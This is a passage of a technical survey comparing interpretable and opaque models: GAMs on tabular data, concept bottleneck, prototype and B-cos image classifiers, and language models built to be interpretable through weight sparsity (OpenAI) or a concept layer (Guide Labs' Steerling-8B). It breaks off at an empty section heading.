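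Neural networks are not clearly ahead of GAMs on tabular data either. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed published comparisons and found no statistically significant effects associated with performance differences in recent years. These results depend on how the original researchers tuned their models, and a lack of significance does not prove that the two perform equally. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a similar finding by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones.

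Rudin and colleagues illustrated the Rashomon effect with FICO loan records, on which logistic regression and boosted trees tied in accuracy while relying on different inputs. A lender who chose the regression would have given up almost no accuracy. But two equally accurate models can make different decisions. If each were wrong about 30% of applicants, they could in principle disagree about as many as 60%. The choice between models that score equally on a benchmark can therefore change which applicants a lender refuses and the reasons it gives them.

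### The cost in training time

Billa and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on 216 real-world data sets. They tested twelve methods, nine for predicting a number and seven for predicting a class, with some used for both. EBMs came first at predicting numbers, though their lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was not statistically significant. EBMs also had a slight advantage at predicting classes, where the results of most other methods overlapped.

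The study also tested the methods on data that differed from the training data. For numerical predictions, it removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training records and tested the models on that quarter. For a house-price model, this could mean training without the most expensive houses and then predicting their prices. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the top three, while decision trees and a polynomial regression fell in the rankings. The most familiar interpretable models may therefore not perform best when conditions change.

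Billa and colleagues emphasise the extra time that some interpretable models take, which they call an "interpretability tax". GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree, took about a hundred times as long to train as the usual shortcut method, but its trees were much smaller and almost as accurate. EBMs, IGANN and polynomial regression also needed ten to a hundred times as much computation as simpler methods.

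But none of the twelve methods is an opaque baseline such as a random forest, a boosted-tree model or a neural network. The comparison can therefore rank interpretable methods against each other, but it cannot measure how much accuracy they lose relative to opaque ones. Nor can it establish that interpretable models take longer to train. GOSDT is slower than the usual way of growing a tree, but that doesn't show whether an EBM would take longer to train than the neural network it might replace. Some of the extra time also comes from making a model more flexible, not more readable. Polynomial regression, for example, was slower than ordinary linear regression and harder to read, because it had many more terms.

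Each final training run had a limit of 300 seconds on a single processor core, so even a hundredfold increase meant minutes at most. The extra time would matter to a company that retrains thousands of models a day, but not to a court that updates one model a year.

### Where opaque models pull ahead

The evidence against interpretable models is strongest where an outcome depends on combinations of many features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but as losing performance when such combinations dominate. An extreme example is a machine with three switches that fails whenever an odd number of them are on. If every combination of settings is equally common, no single switch or pair of switches gives any information about failure, so an EBM with pair terms would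 do no better than guessing. A decision tree with eight leaves would always be right and would still be easy to read. A GAM's failure on a data set therefore doesn't prove that only an opaque model will work there.

Accuracy and simplicity also trade off among interpretable models. When Billa and colleagues predicted numbers, polynomial regression was more accurate than ordinary linear regression, but it has more terms. In the 40-data-set comparison, an EBM was as accurate as the best opaque models, and the compact models were less accurate. On average, then, users in that comparison would lose accuracy only if they needed a model simpler than an EBM.

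Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are a new kind of opaque model. They are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. A user supplies the labelled rows of a new table together with the rows to predict, and the network returns predictions without further training. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, from the newsletter mindfulmodeler, describes results from TabBench V2, a benchmark run by a Paris company on 189 classification tasks. The latest foundation models had an overall win rate of about 83% against boosted trees and tuned neural networks.

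A model can have a high win rate even if its margins are small. The analyst firm AIMultiple tested recent models on 19 data sets, and LimiX-2 came first on 11 of them. But on 15 of the 18 data sets with a single winner, the winner's lead was smaller than the normal variation in its own score across splits of the data. In another test, AIMultiple found that TabPFN and TabICL ranked first on small data sets, with boosted trees near the bottom. GAMs have been most competitive with ordinary neural networks on small data sets, so their advantage there may be shrinking.

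One of AIMultiple's results compares LimiX-2, a foundation model, with logistic regression, an interpretable method. On records of employees' requests for access to company resources, LimiX-2 reached an AUC of 0.898. Logistic regression, the best of the older methods, reached 0.863, and the difference was well outside the normal variation. The regression's readability is debatable, though, because one column has 7,518 different values, and a regression with a separate coefficient for each would be very long.

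The gap between opaque and interpretable models has probably widened on many tables. EBMs were about level with boosted trees in the 40-data-set comparison, and foundation models now usually beat boosted trees. But these results come from different collections of data. TabBench V2 groups its entrants into foundation models, boosted trees and neural networks, with no group for EBMs or other interpretable models, so its 83% does not measure the gap. Measuring it directly would require testing EBMs, with their pair terms switched on, against the latest foundation models on the same tasks.

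Some researchers are trying to transfer the gains to readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which combinations of features a GAM should include. Others build a readable part into a large network. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) introduces NAMformer, which shows each feature's separate effect and predicts about as well as its opaque counterpart. People can follow these effects but not how the network combines features, so benchmark designers could reasonably class NAMformer as either readable or opaque.

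### Whether people understand the interpretable models better

All of these comparisons measure accuracy and assume that the models labelled interpretable are easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested that assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two online studies with 168 people each. People who worked in schools saw models predicting which Portuguese students would fail, and people who worked in property saw models predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

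Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one opaque model, a random forest. For both models, participants saw an overview of which features mattered most. They also saw the interpretable model's tree diagram or formula. For the random forest, some participants also saw an explanation from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a single prediction among the input features, and the rest saw only the overview. Participants then had to predict each model's output for a new student or house and name the feature most important to the model overall.

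Scores did not differ statistically significantly between interpretable and opaque models on either task, and if anything were better for the opaque ones. Participants in both studies rated the interpretable models as more confusing, by a statistically significant margin. They did particularly badly with the decision tree when asked about the most important feature. In the housing study, their answers for the tree split almost evenly between three features, with 30, 24 and 20 of 76 votes, while 71 of 84 participants chose the same feature for the linear regression. Bell and colleagues think many people picked the feature at the top or bottom of the tree diagram, even though the overview ranked the features differently.

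These results have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The wording of the question about the most important feature confused some participants, who answered for a single case instead of the whole model. Participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the survey, and their answers didn't affect any real student or house. The random forest also came with a summary of which features mattered in its predictions, so in effect the studies tested whether a diagram or formula helps people who already have a summary. The studies included no GAMs, so they don't show how well people read a GAM's curves.

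Bell and colleagues also measured accuracy, and how much worse the interpretable models did depended on the measure. In both studies, the best opaque and best interpretable models were within one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. But officials often have the resources to act on only some cases, so the researchers also calculated precision among the quarter of cases that a model scored highest, meaning the share of its positive predictions there that were right. For students, the best opaque and best interpretable models tied at 77%. For houses, XGBoost reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. Participants did not see XGBoost, however. The random forest they saw also scored 78% on houses, so the studies did not test how well people understand the model with the higher precision.

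The accuracy scores in the other benchmarks are valid whether or not people understand the models. But a benchmark that limits a tree to seven leaves only measures how much accuracy the tree loses when it is kept small. It doesn't show whether people understand the smaller tree better, which probably depends on who is reading and why. A teacher with ten minutes may do as well with a short summary of a random forest, while an auditor who must confirm that a lender never uses postcodes can check every branch of a small tree but would have to trust the summary.

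## Image classifiers built to be interpretable

Interpretable models are harder to build for images than for tables. A column in a bank's records already has a meaning, so a loan officer can read the curve that a GAM fits to it. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and a person can't learn anything about the subject from any single one. If a bird moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel changes even though the species is the same. A scorecard over raw pixels would therefore be both unreadable and inaccurate. An interpretable image classifier has to learn the parts or properties it uses, and its designers need a way to make what it learns meaningful to people.

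### Predicting through named concepts

One way to make an image classifier interpretable is to name in advance the quantities it will base its predictions on. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. For birds they used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts. The first part of the network scores a photograph on each concept, and the second predicts the species from those scores alone.

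Suppose the first part scores a photograph of a cardinal 0.9 for "red wings" and 0.1 for "crest", because the crest is blurred. The second part might score cardinal as 2 × red + 3 × crest, which gives 2.1, and summer tanager, a red bird without a crest, as 3 × red − 2 × crest, which gives 2.5. The model predicts a tanager. If a birdwatcher who can see the crest changes the crest score to 1, the totals become 4.8 for cardinal and 0.7 for tanager.

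Training reduces two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss compares the concept scores with the annotations, and the task loss compares the predicted species with the true one. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. An independent bottleneck trains the second part on the true annotations. A sequential one trains it on the scores that the finished first part produces. A joint one trains both parts together to minimise

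task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network, free to use its 112 numbers for anything.

The second task was to grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. The X-ray column gives the root mean squared error, which is roughly how far a typical prediction is from the correct grade.

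| Model | X-ray error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and the sequential version needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use these ten features to decide the grade, so the concepts leave out little that matters. On birds, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two versions were more than six points less accurate.

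Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case, linear regression with k concepts and d inputs. As the number of training examples grows, the bottleneck's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d) × label noise + concept noise) / (label noise + concept noise)

where both noise terms are variances. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and label noise four times the concept noise, the ratio is at most about 0.21. Clean concept labels can thus make up for noisy outcomes, provided that the concepts are few and informative.

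To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the data set. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes. The corrections simulated experts who never made a mistake, and the researchers say that proving a benefit for real radiologists would take more careful human studies.

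Correcting a model's concept scores doesn't always improve its predictions. When the researchers trained a joint X-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, supplying the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. The model's scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after, so its second part could not use the true values properly.

The bottleneck had a clearer advantage when the test images differed from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share each attribute, so the attributes were less tied to particular backgrounds.

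### Comparing patches with stored examples

Annotating concepts is expensive. The prototype network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids that expense because it needs only species labels. Rudin, a co-author, thought designers could build interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

The network first turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers describing each cell. It then measures how close each cell is to a set of prototypes, ten per species. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so a person can look at the patch. The network keeps only each prototype's best match in the new photograph and scores each species with a weighted sum of these similarities. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a stored woodpecker head with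 a similarity of 6.5 and its wing matched a stored wing with 4.4, and both matches added to the score for that species.

Chen and colleagues built prototype versions of six standard networks and tested them on cropped CUB photographs. The prototype versions ranged from 2.9 points more accurate than the ordinary network (78.0% against 75.1%, for VGG-19) to 3.5 points less accurate (78.0% against 81.5%, for ResNet-152). Adding the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. But ordinary networks usually improve when combined too, so this doesn't show that prototypes don't reduce accuracy.

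The explanation is also less complete than it looks. A person can see which patches matched, but an opaque network produced the numbers that made them match. The match may also depend on pixels outside the highlighted patch. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cell deep inside a network need not correspond to the same place in the image, because it can draw on pixels from far away.

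### Tracing a prediction back to the pixels

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the arithmetic inside the network instead. An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. This weighted sum equals the length of the input vector times the length of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

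output = length of input × |cosine|^B × sign of the cosine

When the angle between a neuron's weights and its input is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so with B = 2 the neuron produces a quarter of its maximum output instead of half. It gets close to the maximum only when its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images.

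For any given image, each layer amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole network, and

output = W(x) × x

holds exactly. Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the class score, apart from a fixed constant. The resulting attribution map is faithful by construction. Many ordinary networks have an exact linear summary of this kind too, but Böhle and colleagues note that people generally can't make sense of the weights. In B-cos networks the weights look like the object.

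However, the matrix is different for every image, so the map explains only one prediction and doesn't give a rule that a person could apply to other images.

On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, B-cos versions of four standard networks came close to the accuracy of the originals. VGG-11 improved from 69.0% to 69.6%, while ResNet-34 fell from 73.3% to 71.7%, DenseNet-121 from 74.4% to 73.3% and Inception-v3 from 77.3% to 75.4%. Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet to 74.4%, matching the off-the-shelf original, which had no extra training. B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) later extended the method to transformers, the architecture that many newer image models use.

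The design itself involved a small trade-off. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 93.8% to 92.4%, but made the maps better at picking out the right picture in a grid of several.

### What else a concept score can carry

Concept bottlenecks are meant to explain more than attribution maps by giving reasons in words. The main objection to them is leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a network gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for cardinals and 0.93 for tanagers. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that such a score no longer works as the probability that the concept is present. A bottleneck might therefore match an ordinary network's accuracy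 because its predictions are no longer limited to the named concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines a concept as leaking information about the task if its score has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does. Knowing the score then narrows down the label more than knowing the true concept would. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

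One test for leakage, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021), is to remove concepts. A single attribute can't identify one of 200 species, so without leakage, accuracy should fall sharply as concepts are removed. When Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts on CUB, independent bottlenecks lost more accuracy than those with fewer safeguards against leakage, probably because the others used leaked information in place of the missing concepts.

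Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings of letters or with vocabulary from Roman law, and in both cases the models scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. Like several recent bottlenecks, these models start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. They compute each concept score as a weighted sum of those numbers and the label as a weighted sum of the concept scores, so the label is itself a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers. With enough concepts, such a model can do whatever a classifier without concepts would do.

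To address this, the researchers compute the concept scores with a small non-linear network, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the non-linear network, using irrelevant concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. But a model that scores in the eighties with relevant concepts must still classify more than half the images correctly with irrelevant ones, when guessing would get 1%.

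They also propose checking a list of concepts before training by measuring whether each image matches a few concepts strongly or all of them weakly. Their measure is the entropy over the 100 best-matching concepts, which would be 4.61 if all 100 matched equally well. On ImageNet100, random strings scored 4.57 and relevant concepts 3.66. On CUB, the human-annotated attributes scored 4.31, not far below the 4.55 for random strings.

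Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each CUB photograph, and the best one identified 37.5% of birds correctly, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because only one online worker annotated each photograph, and an image can show shades of colour that a yes-or-no attribute leaves out. Still, the gap is large enough that it's unclear where the rest of the concept models' accuracy comes from.

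The labels partly explain this. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy annotations by majority vote, giving every photograph of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged, even in photographs that hid the wings. Saralajew and colleagues found that these shared labels agree with the individual annotations only about 82% of the time, yet Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models predicted the shared labels with about 97% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score that far above 82% only by recognising the species from other cues and filling in its usual attributes.

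To see how much those other cues matter, they restricted a network so that it computed each concept score from one small patch of the image. The accuracy with which they could predict species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, near the level that the annotations alone support. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head. This also casts doubt on whether a person can usefully correct the scores. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, the second part of the network has learned to treat it as evidence about the species. A person who corrects the score after looking at the beak then changes the prediction in a way that doesn't reflect what they saw.

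### Replies to the leakage objection

The most direct fix is to round each concept score to 0 or 1, which removes the decimals that could carry extra information. This isn't enough on CUB, because each species has its own pattern of shared labels. A network can recognise the bird by any means and output the matching pattern, from which the second part can identify the species.

Other designs loosen the restriction to recover accuracy. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The person sees a score computed from the list, but the second part of the network uses the list itself, which can carry details that the concept's name leaves out. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe these models as leaking information about the task by design, and also found leakage between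 concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be even less interpretable than plain bottlenecks. In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, the displayed scores were not enough to reconstruct the models' predictions, because some of the information about species was only in the lists. When the researchers covered the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the concept's score hardly changed.

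A designer can also add unnamed channels, extra numbers that pass from the image to the second part alongside the concepts. These help when the list of concepts is too short, but Koh and colleagues warned that they prevent a person from fully correcting a concept, because an unnamed channel may carry the same information. For example, changing "crest" from no to yes may leave the prediction unchanged. A person reading the concepts also can't tell how much of the decision came through the unnamed channels.

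Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is acceptable because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must either make more mistakes or get the information some other way. Preventing leakage wouldn't make the explanation complete, since it would still lack the concept of scales. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well when someone has set every concept to its true value, so that corrections remain useful, and calls leakage benign if the model can still do this.

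How convincing this is depends on what the explanation is for. A birdwatcher who wants to fix a wrong prediction needs corrections to work, and benign leakage allows that. But it gives an auditor no assurance that a diagnosis depended only on the named findings. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is acceptable when concepts are missing, but add that judging a particular case requires knowing where the extra information comes from.

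### The gap with pretrained encoders

*Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reported that concept bottlenecks often performed worse than unrestricted models. Pretrained encoders have since narrowed the gap on some data sets. Tapli and colleagues used a language model to list concepts for each class and a vision-language model, which measures how well a text matches an image, to supply the target scores, so nobody had to annotate the photographs. They also trained the final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier, and compared their bottleneck with a linear probe, a single layer of weighted sums trained directly on the same encoder's output. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet100 with the best and worst of four vision-language models.

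| Encoder | Linear probe | Bottleneck, best | Bottleneck, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.6% |

The bottleneck lowered performance by 0.4 to 1.2 points with the best vision-language model and by 3.0 to 5.7 points with the worst. The choice of encoder mattered more than the bottleneck, since the best bottleneck on the Perception Encoder beat the unrestricted probes on the other three encoders. The encoders remain opaque, so a person can follow the step from concepts to label but not the step from pixels to concepts.

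The gap was much wider on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. With a ResNet encoder, the bottleneck reached 35.4% and the linear probe 47.3%, even after the bottleneck had learned from the probe. That test used SAIL, the weakest of the four vision-language models on ImageNet100, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. On the full ImageNet, Tapli and colleagues' best bottleneck scored 81.6%. An earlier bottleneck, LaBo, had scored 84.0%, but with a different encoder. Neither figure shows how much accuracy is lost by using a bottleneck, because that requires a comparison with an unrestricted classifier on the same encoder.

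*AnyBottle* (2026) introduces a method that starts with few concepts and adds more where the bottleneck disagrees with an opaque teacher model. The bottleneck matched the teacher's accuracy on most of six data sets, came within two points on the dog-breed and skin-lesion sets, and beat it on flowers. A short list of concepts leaves less room for leakage, but matching the teacher's accuracy doesn't rule it out. The near-ties on ImageNet100 don't rule it out either. Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether bottlenecks trained to imitate an unrestricted classifier carry information about the label outside their named concepts.

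## Language models trained to be interpretable

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Making one interpretable is harder than making a bird classifier interpretable, because no short list of attributes covers everything people write about. Two teams have nevertheless trained language models to be interpretable from the start. Researchers at OpenAI built small models whose individual connections a person can trace, but needed at least a hundred times the usual computation. The company Guide Labs built a much larger model whose last step runs through named concepts, and says this had only small drawbacks.

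### Setting almost all the weights to zero

Both teams used transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads some entries in the list, called channels, and adds its results to the list. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layers between attention layers process each token separately, using units called neurons.

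In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the model may spread a single concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made this spreading difficult by removing most of the connections.

They did so during training. After every update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each layer's tables of weights and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the numbers at each point in the network to be active at once.

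One part of the model stayed dense. It is a table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the model would have to use its few connections to memorise which tokens commonly follow which. The table has millions of entries, but each has a simple meaning, so the table does not make the model harder to understand.

The models learned from Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They were therefore far narrower than a general-purpose chatbot.

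### Finding and measuring a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different commands to add to each.

For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task.

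1. The algorithm gives every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel.
2. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it can no longer carry information about the current input.
3. The algorithm adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
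4. It settles on the smallest circuit whose loss on the task is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

The model's score is the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks. A lower score means a more interpretable model. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, switching off only the circuit. Performance on the task collapsed, which shows that no other part of the model was doing the same work.

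The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must choose between `")` and `')`.

First, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

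An attention layer then carries this information to the end of the text. Attention layers select which earlier tokens to copy from by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. Here the query is always the same positive number and the key is the detector's value, so the layer picks out the opening mark and copies the type neuron's value from there to the last token. That value is positive, which favours `")`. After an opening single quotation mark, it would be negative and favour `')`.

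This account fully explains how the model closes quotations in the test examples, but the circuit's parts also do other work. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. In ordinary code, some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning and others did not.

### A predicted failure that dense models shared

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In Python, a simple list looks like `[1, 2]` and a list inside another list looks like `[[1, 2]]`, so the model has to track how many lists are open.

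In the circuit, one channel is active at every opening bracket, and an attention layer averages that channel over all the text so far instead of counting brackets directly. A later attention layer predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

An average is an unreliable way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. In an invented example, the channel is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. If two of the first ten tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2, and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the same two brackets are spread over forty tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model wrongly predicts one. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should make the model predict two closing brackets when only one is needed.

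Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the model, and both were correct. A comment with unmatched brackets made it close a simple list twice, and it closed a very long nested list only once. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so understanding the interpretable model had revealed a weakness in models whose counting nobody had traced.

The researchers were less sure of a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. It appears to work in two steps. Where the code creates the variable, one attention layer copies the name `current` onto the token that shows the type. When the name comes up again, another layer uses it to find that token and retrieve the type.

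The researchers chose these three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket and variable circuits without already knowing which task to look for.

### What sparsity costs

At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size made the circuits even smaller but raised the pretraining loss, so interpretability and performance trade off within this design.

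When the number of non-zero weights was held constant, a wider model performed better and was easier to interpret, with a lower loss and smaller circuits. A wider model has more possible connections and needs fewer for each neuron. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

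The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form solid blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other circuits.

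Gao and colleagues think better training methods and software could make sparse models of this kind considerably more efficient. They argue that these models still could not become as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed hardware. They consider such sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model to match the dense model's computations, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark. A similar edit, to a channel for lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two tests on four-layer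 models show that the method can work, but they don't establish how often it will.

Circuit size is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, because a small circuit can still contain neurons that nobody can describe. Freezing the unused nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. A stricter one would replace them with values from other, randomly chosen texts and check that nodes with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. The researchers say their circuits do not fully pass the stricter test.

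### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs kept the transformer's weights dense and changed its final stage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights. It is a diffusion language model, meaning that it learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

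In an ordinary transformer, an output layer converts the final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. Steerling first splits that list into three parts.

- The known part is a weighted sum of concepts that have names. There are 33,732 of these, mostly topics but also tones of voice and other attributes.
- The unknown part is a weighted sum of about three times as many concepts that the model develops for itself and that have no names.
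- The residual is whatever the other two parts leave out.

Each part adds separately to a token's score. The invented example below shows how the score for the word "verdict" might break down.

| Source | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Known concept: criminal trials | +2.1 |
| Known concept: formal tone | +0.9 |
| Unknown concepts | +1.5 |
| Residual | +0.5 |
| Total score | 5.0 |

The sum is exact, so someone who wants to know how much "criminal trials" favoured this word can read off the answer.

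Training such a model requires concept labels for its training text, and no suitable collection existed. Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the remaining text, about 11 billion passages in all. The company then tested the results by showing people lists of words associated with each concept. In the first test, on 100 concepts, people judged 17% of the lists too incoherent to form a recognisable concept. In the second, on 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted each list. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names that other people had written scored 3.50.

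The model is trained both to predict text and to match the concept labels. Further penalties encourage the unknown part to account for what the known part misses, without duplicating it.

Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the transformer's original list of numbers. When the residual is present, the concept layer doesn't limit what information reaches the output layer. Training encourages the model to use concepts through the penalties and by randomly switching off some of the residual, at first 10% and later 30%. Guide Labs tried removing the residual entirely in smaller models, but kept it because performance fell too much.

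### What the scaling experiments measured

To test whether the performance penalty grows with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models: ordinary models that predict the next token from left to right, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four computing budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget.

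They then fitted a curve in which the lowest loss is proportional to computation raised to a power. A more negative power means loss falls faster as computation increases.

| Type of model | Power without concepts | Power with concepts | Fall in loss from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

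A shift in the power means that the gap in loss is not fixed. Taken literally, these numbers imply that the models with concepts are catching up and would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues, however, describe the differences as a small, fixed offset and "not a scaling tax".

The researchers don't draw that conclusion, because they think the smallest models distort the curve. Every model has the same library of concepts, whatever its size. In a model with 10 million weights outside the concept layer, the layer accounts for about 89% of all weights, compared with about 4% in Steerling. The smallest concept models are therefore unusually inefficient, which makes the later improvement look faster than it is. The experiments do support the claim that the loss added by the concept layer did not grow over the range tested. The fitted powers do not show how much the concept layer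 raises the loss of an eight-billion-weight model.

A more flexible curve, which lets the loss level off at a minimum, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The error is small given how much larger Steerling is than the models used to make the prediction. This shows that a concept model's loss is fairly predictable, but not that it equals an ordinary model's. The estimated minimum is also very uncertain. It was lower with concepts than without for both types of model, but the margins of error overlap in both cases.

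The same experiments measured interpretability in four ways, and all four improved with more computation. The models identified concepts better, separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly, and relied less on the residual, and their concepts more strongly favoured words that matched the concepts' names.

The "concept contribution" is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. It reached 88% in Steerling before instruction tuning, but it counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. In the "verdict" example it would be 90%, although known concepts supply only 60% of the score.

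The loss for identifying concepts, averaged over all the labels, was 0.002. Almost every concept is absent from any given passage, so a low loss is easy to reach. If a typical passage had ten concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0027. The improvement with scale may be real, but a loss of 0.002 is not enough to show that the model recognises concepts well.

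### Steerling against other models

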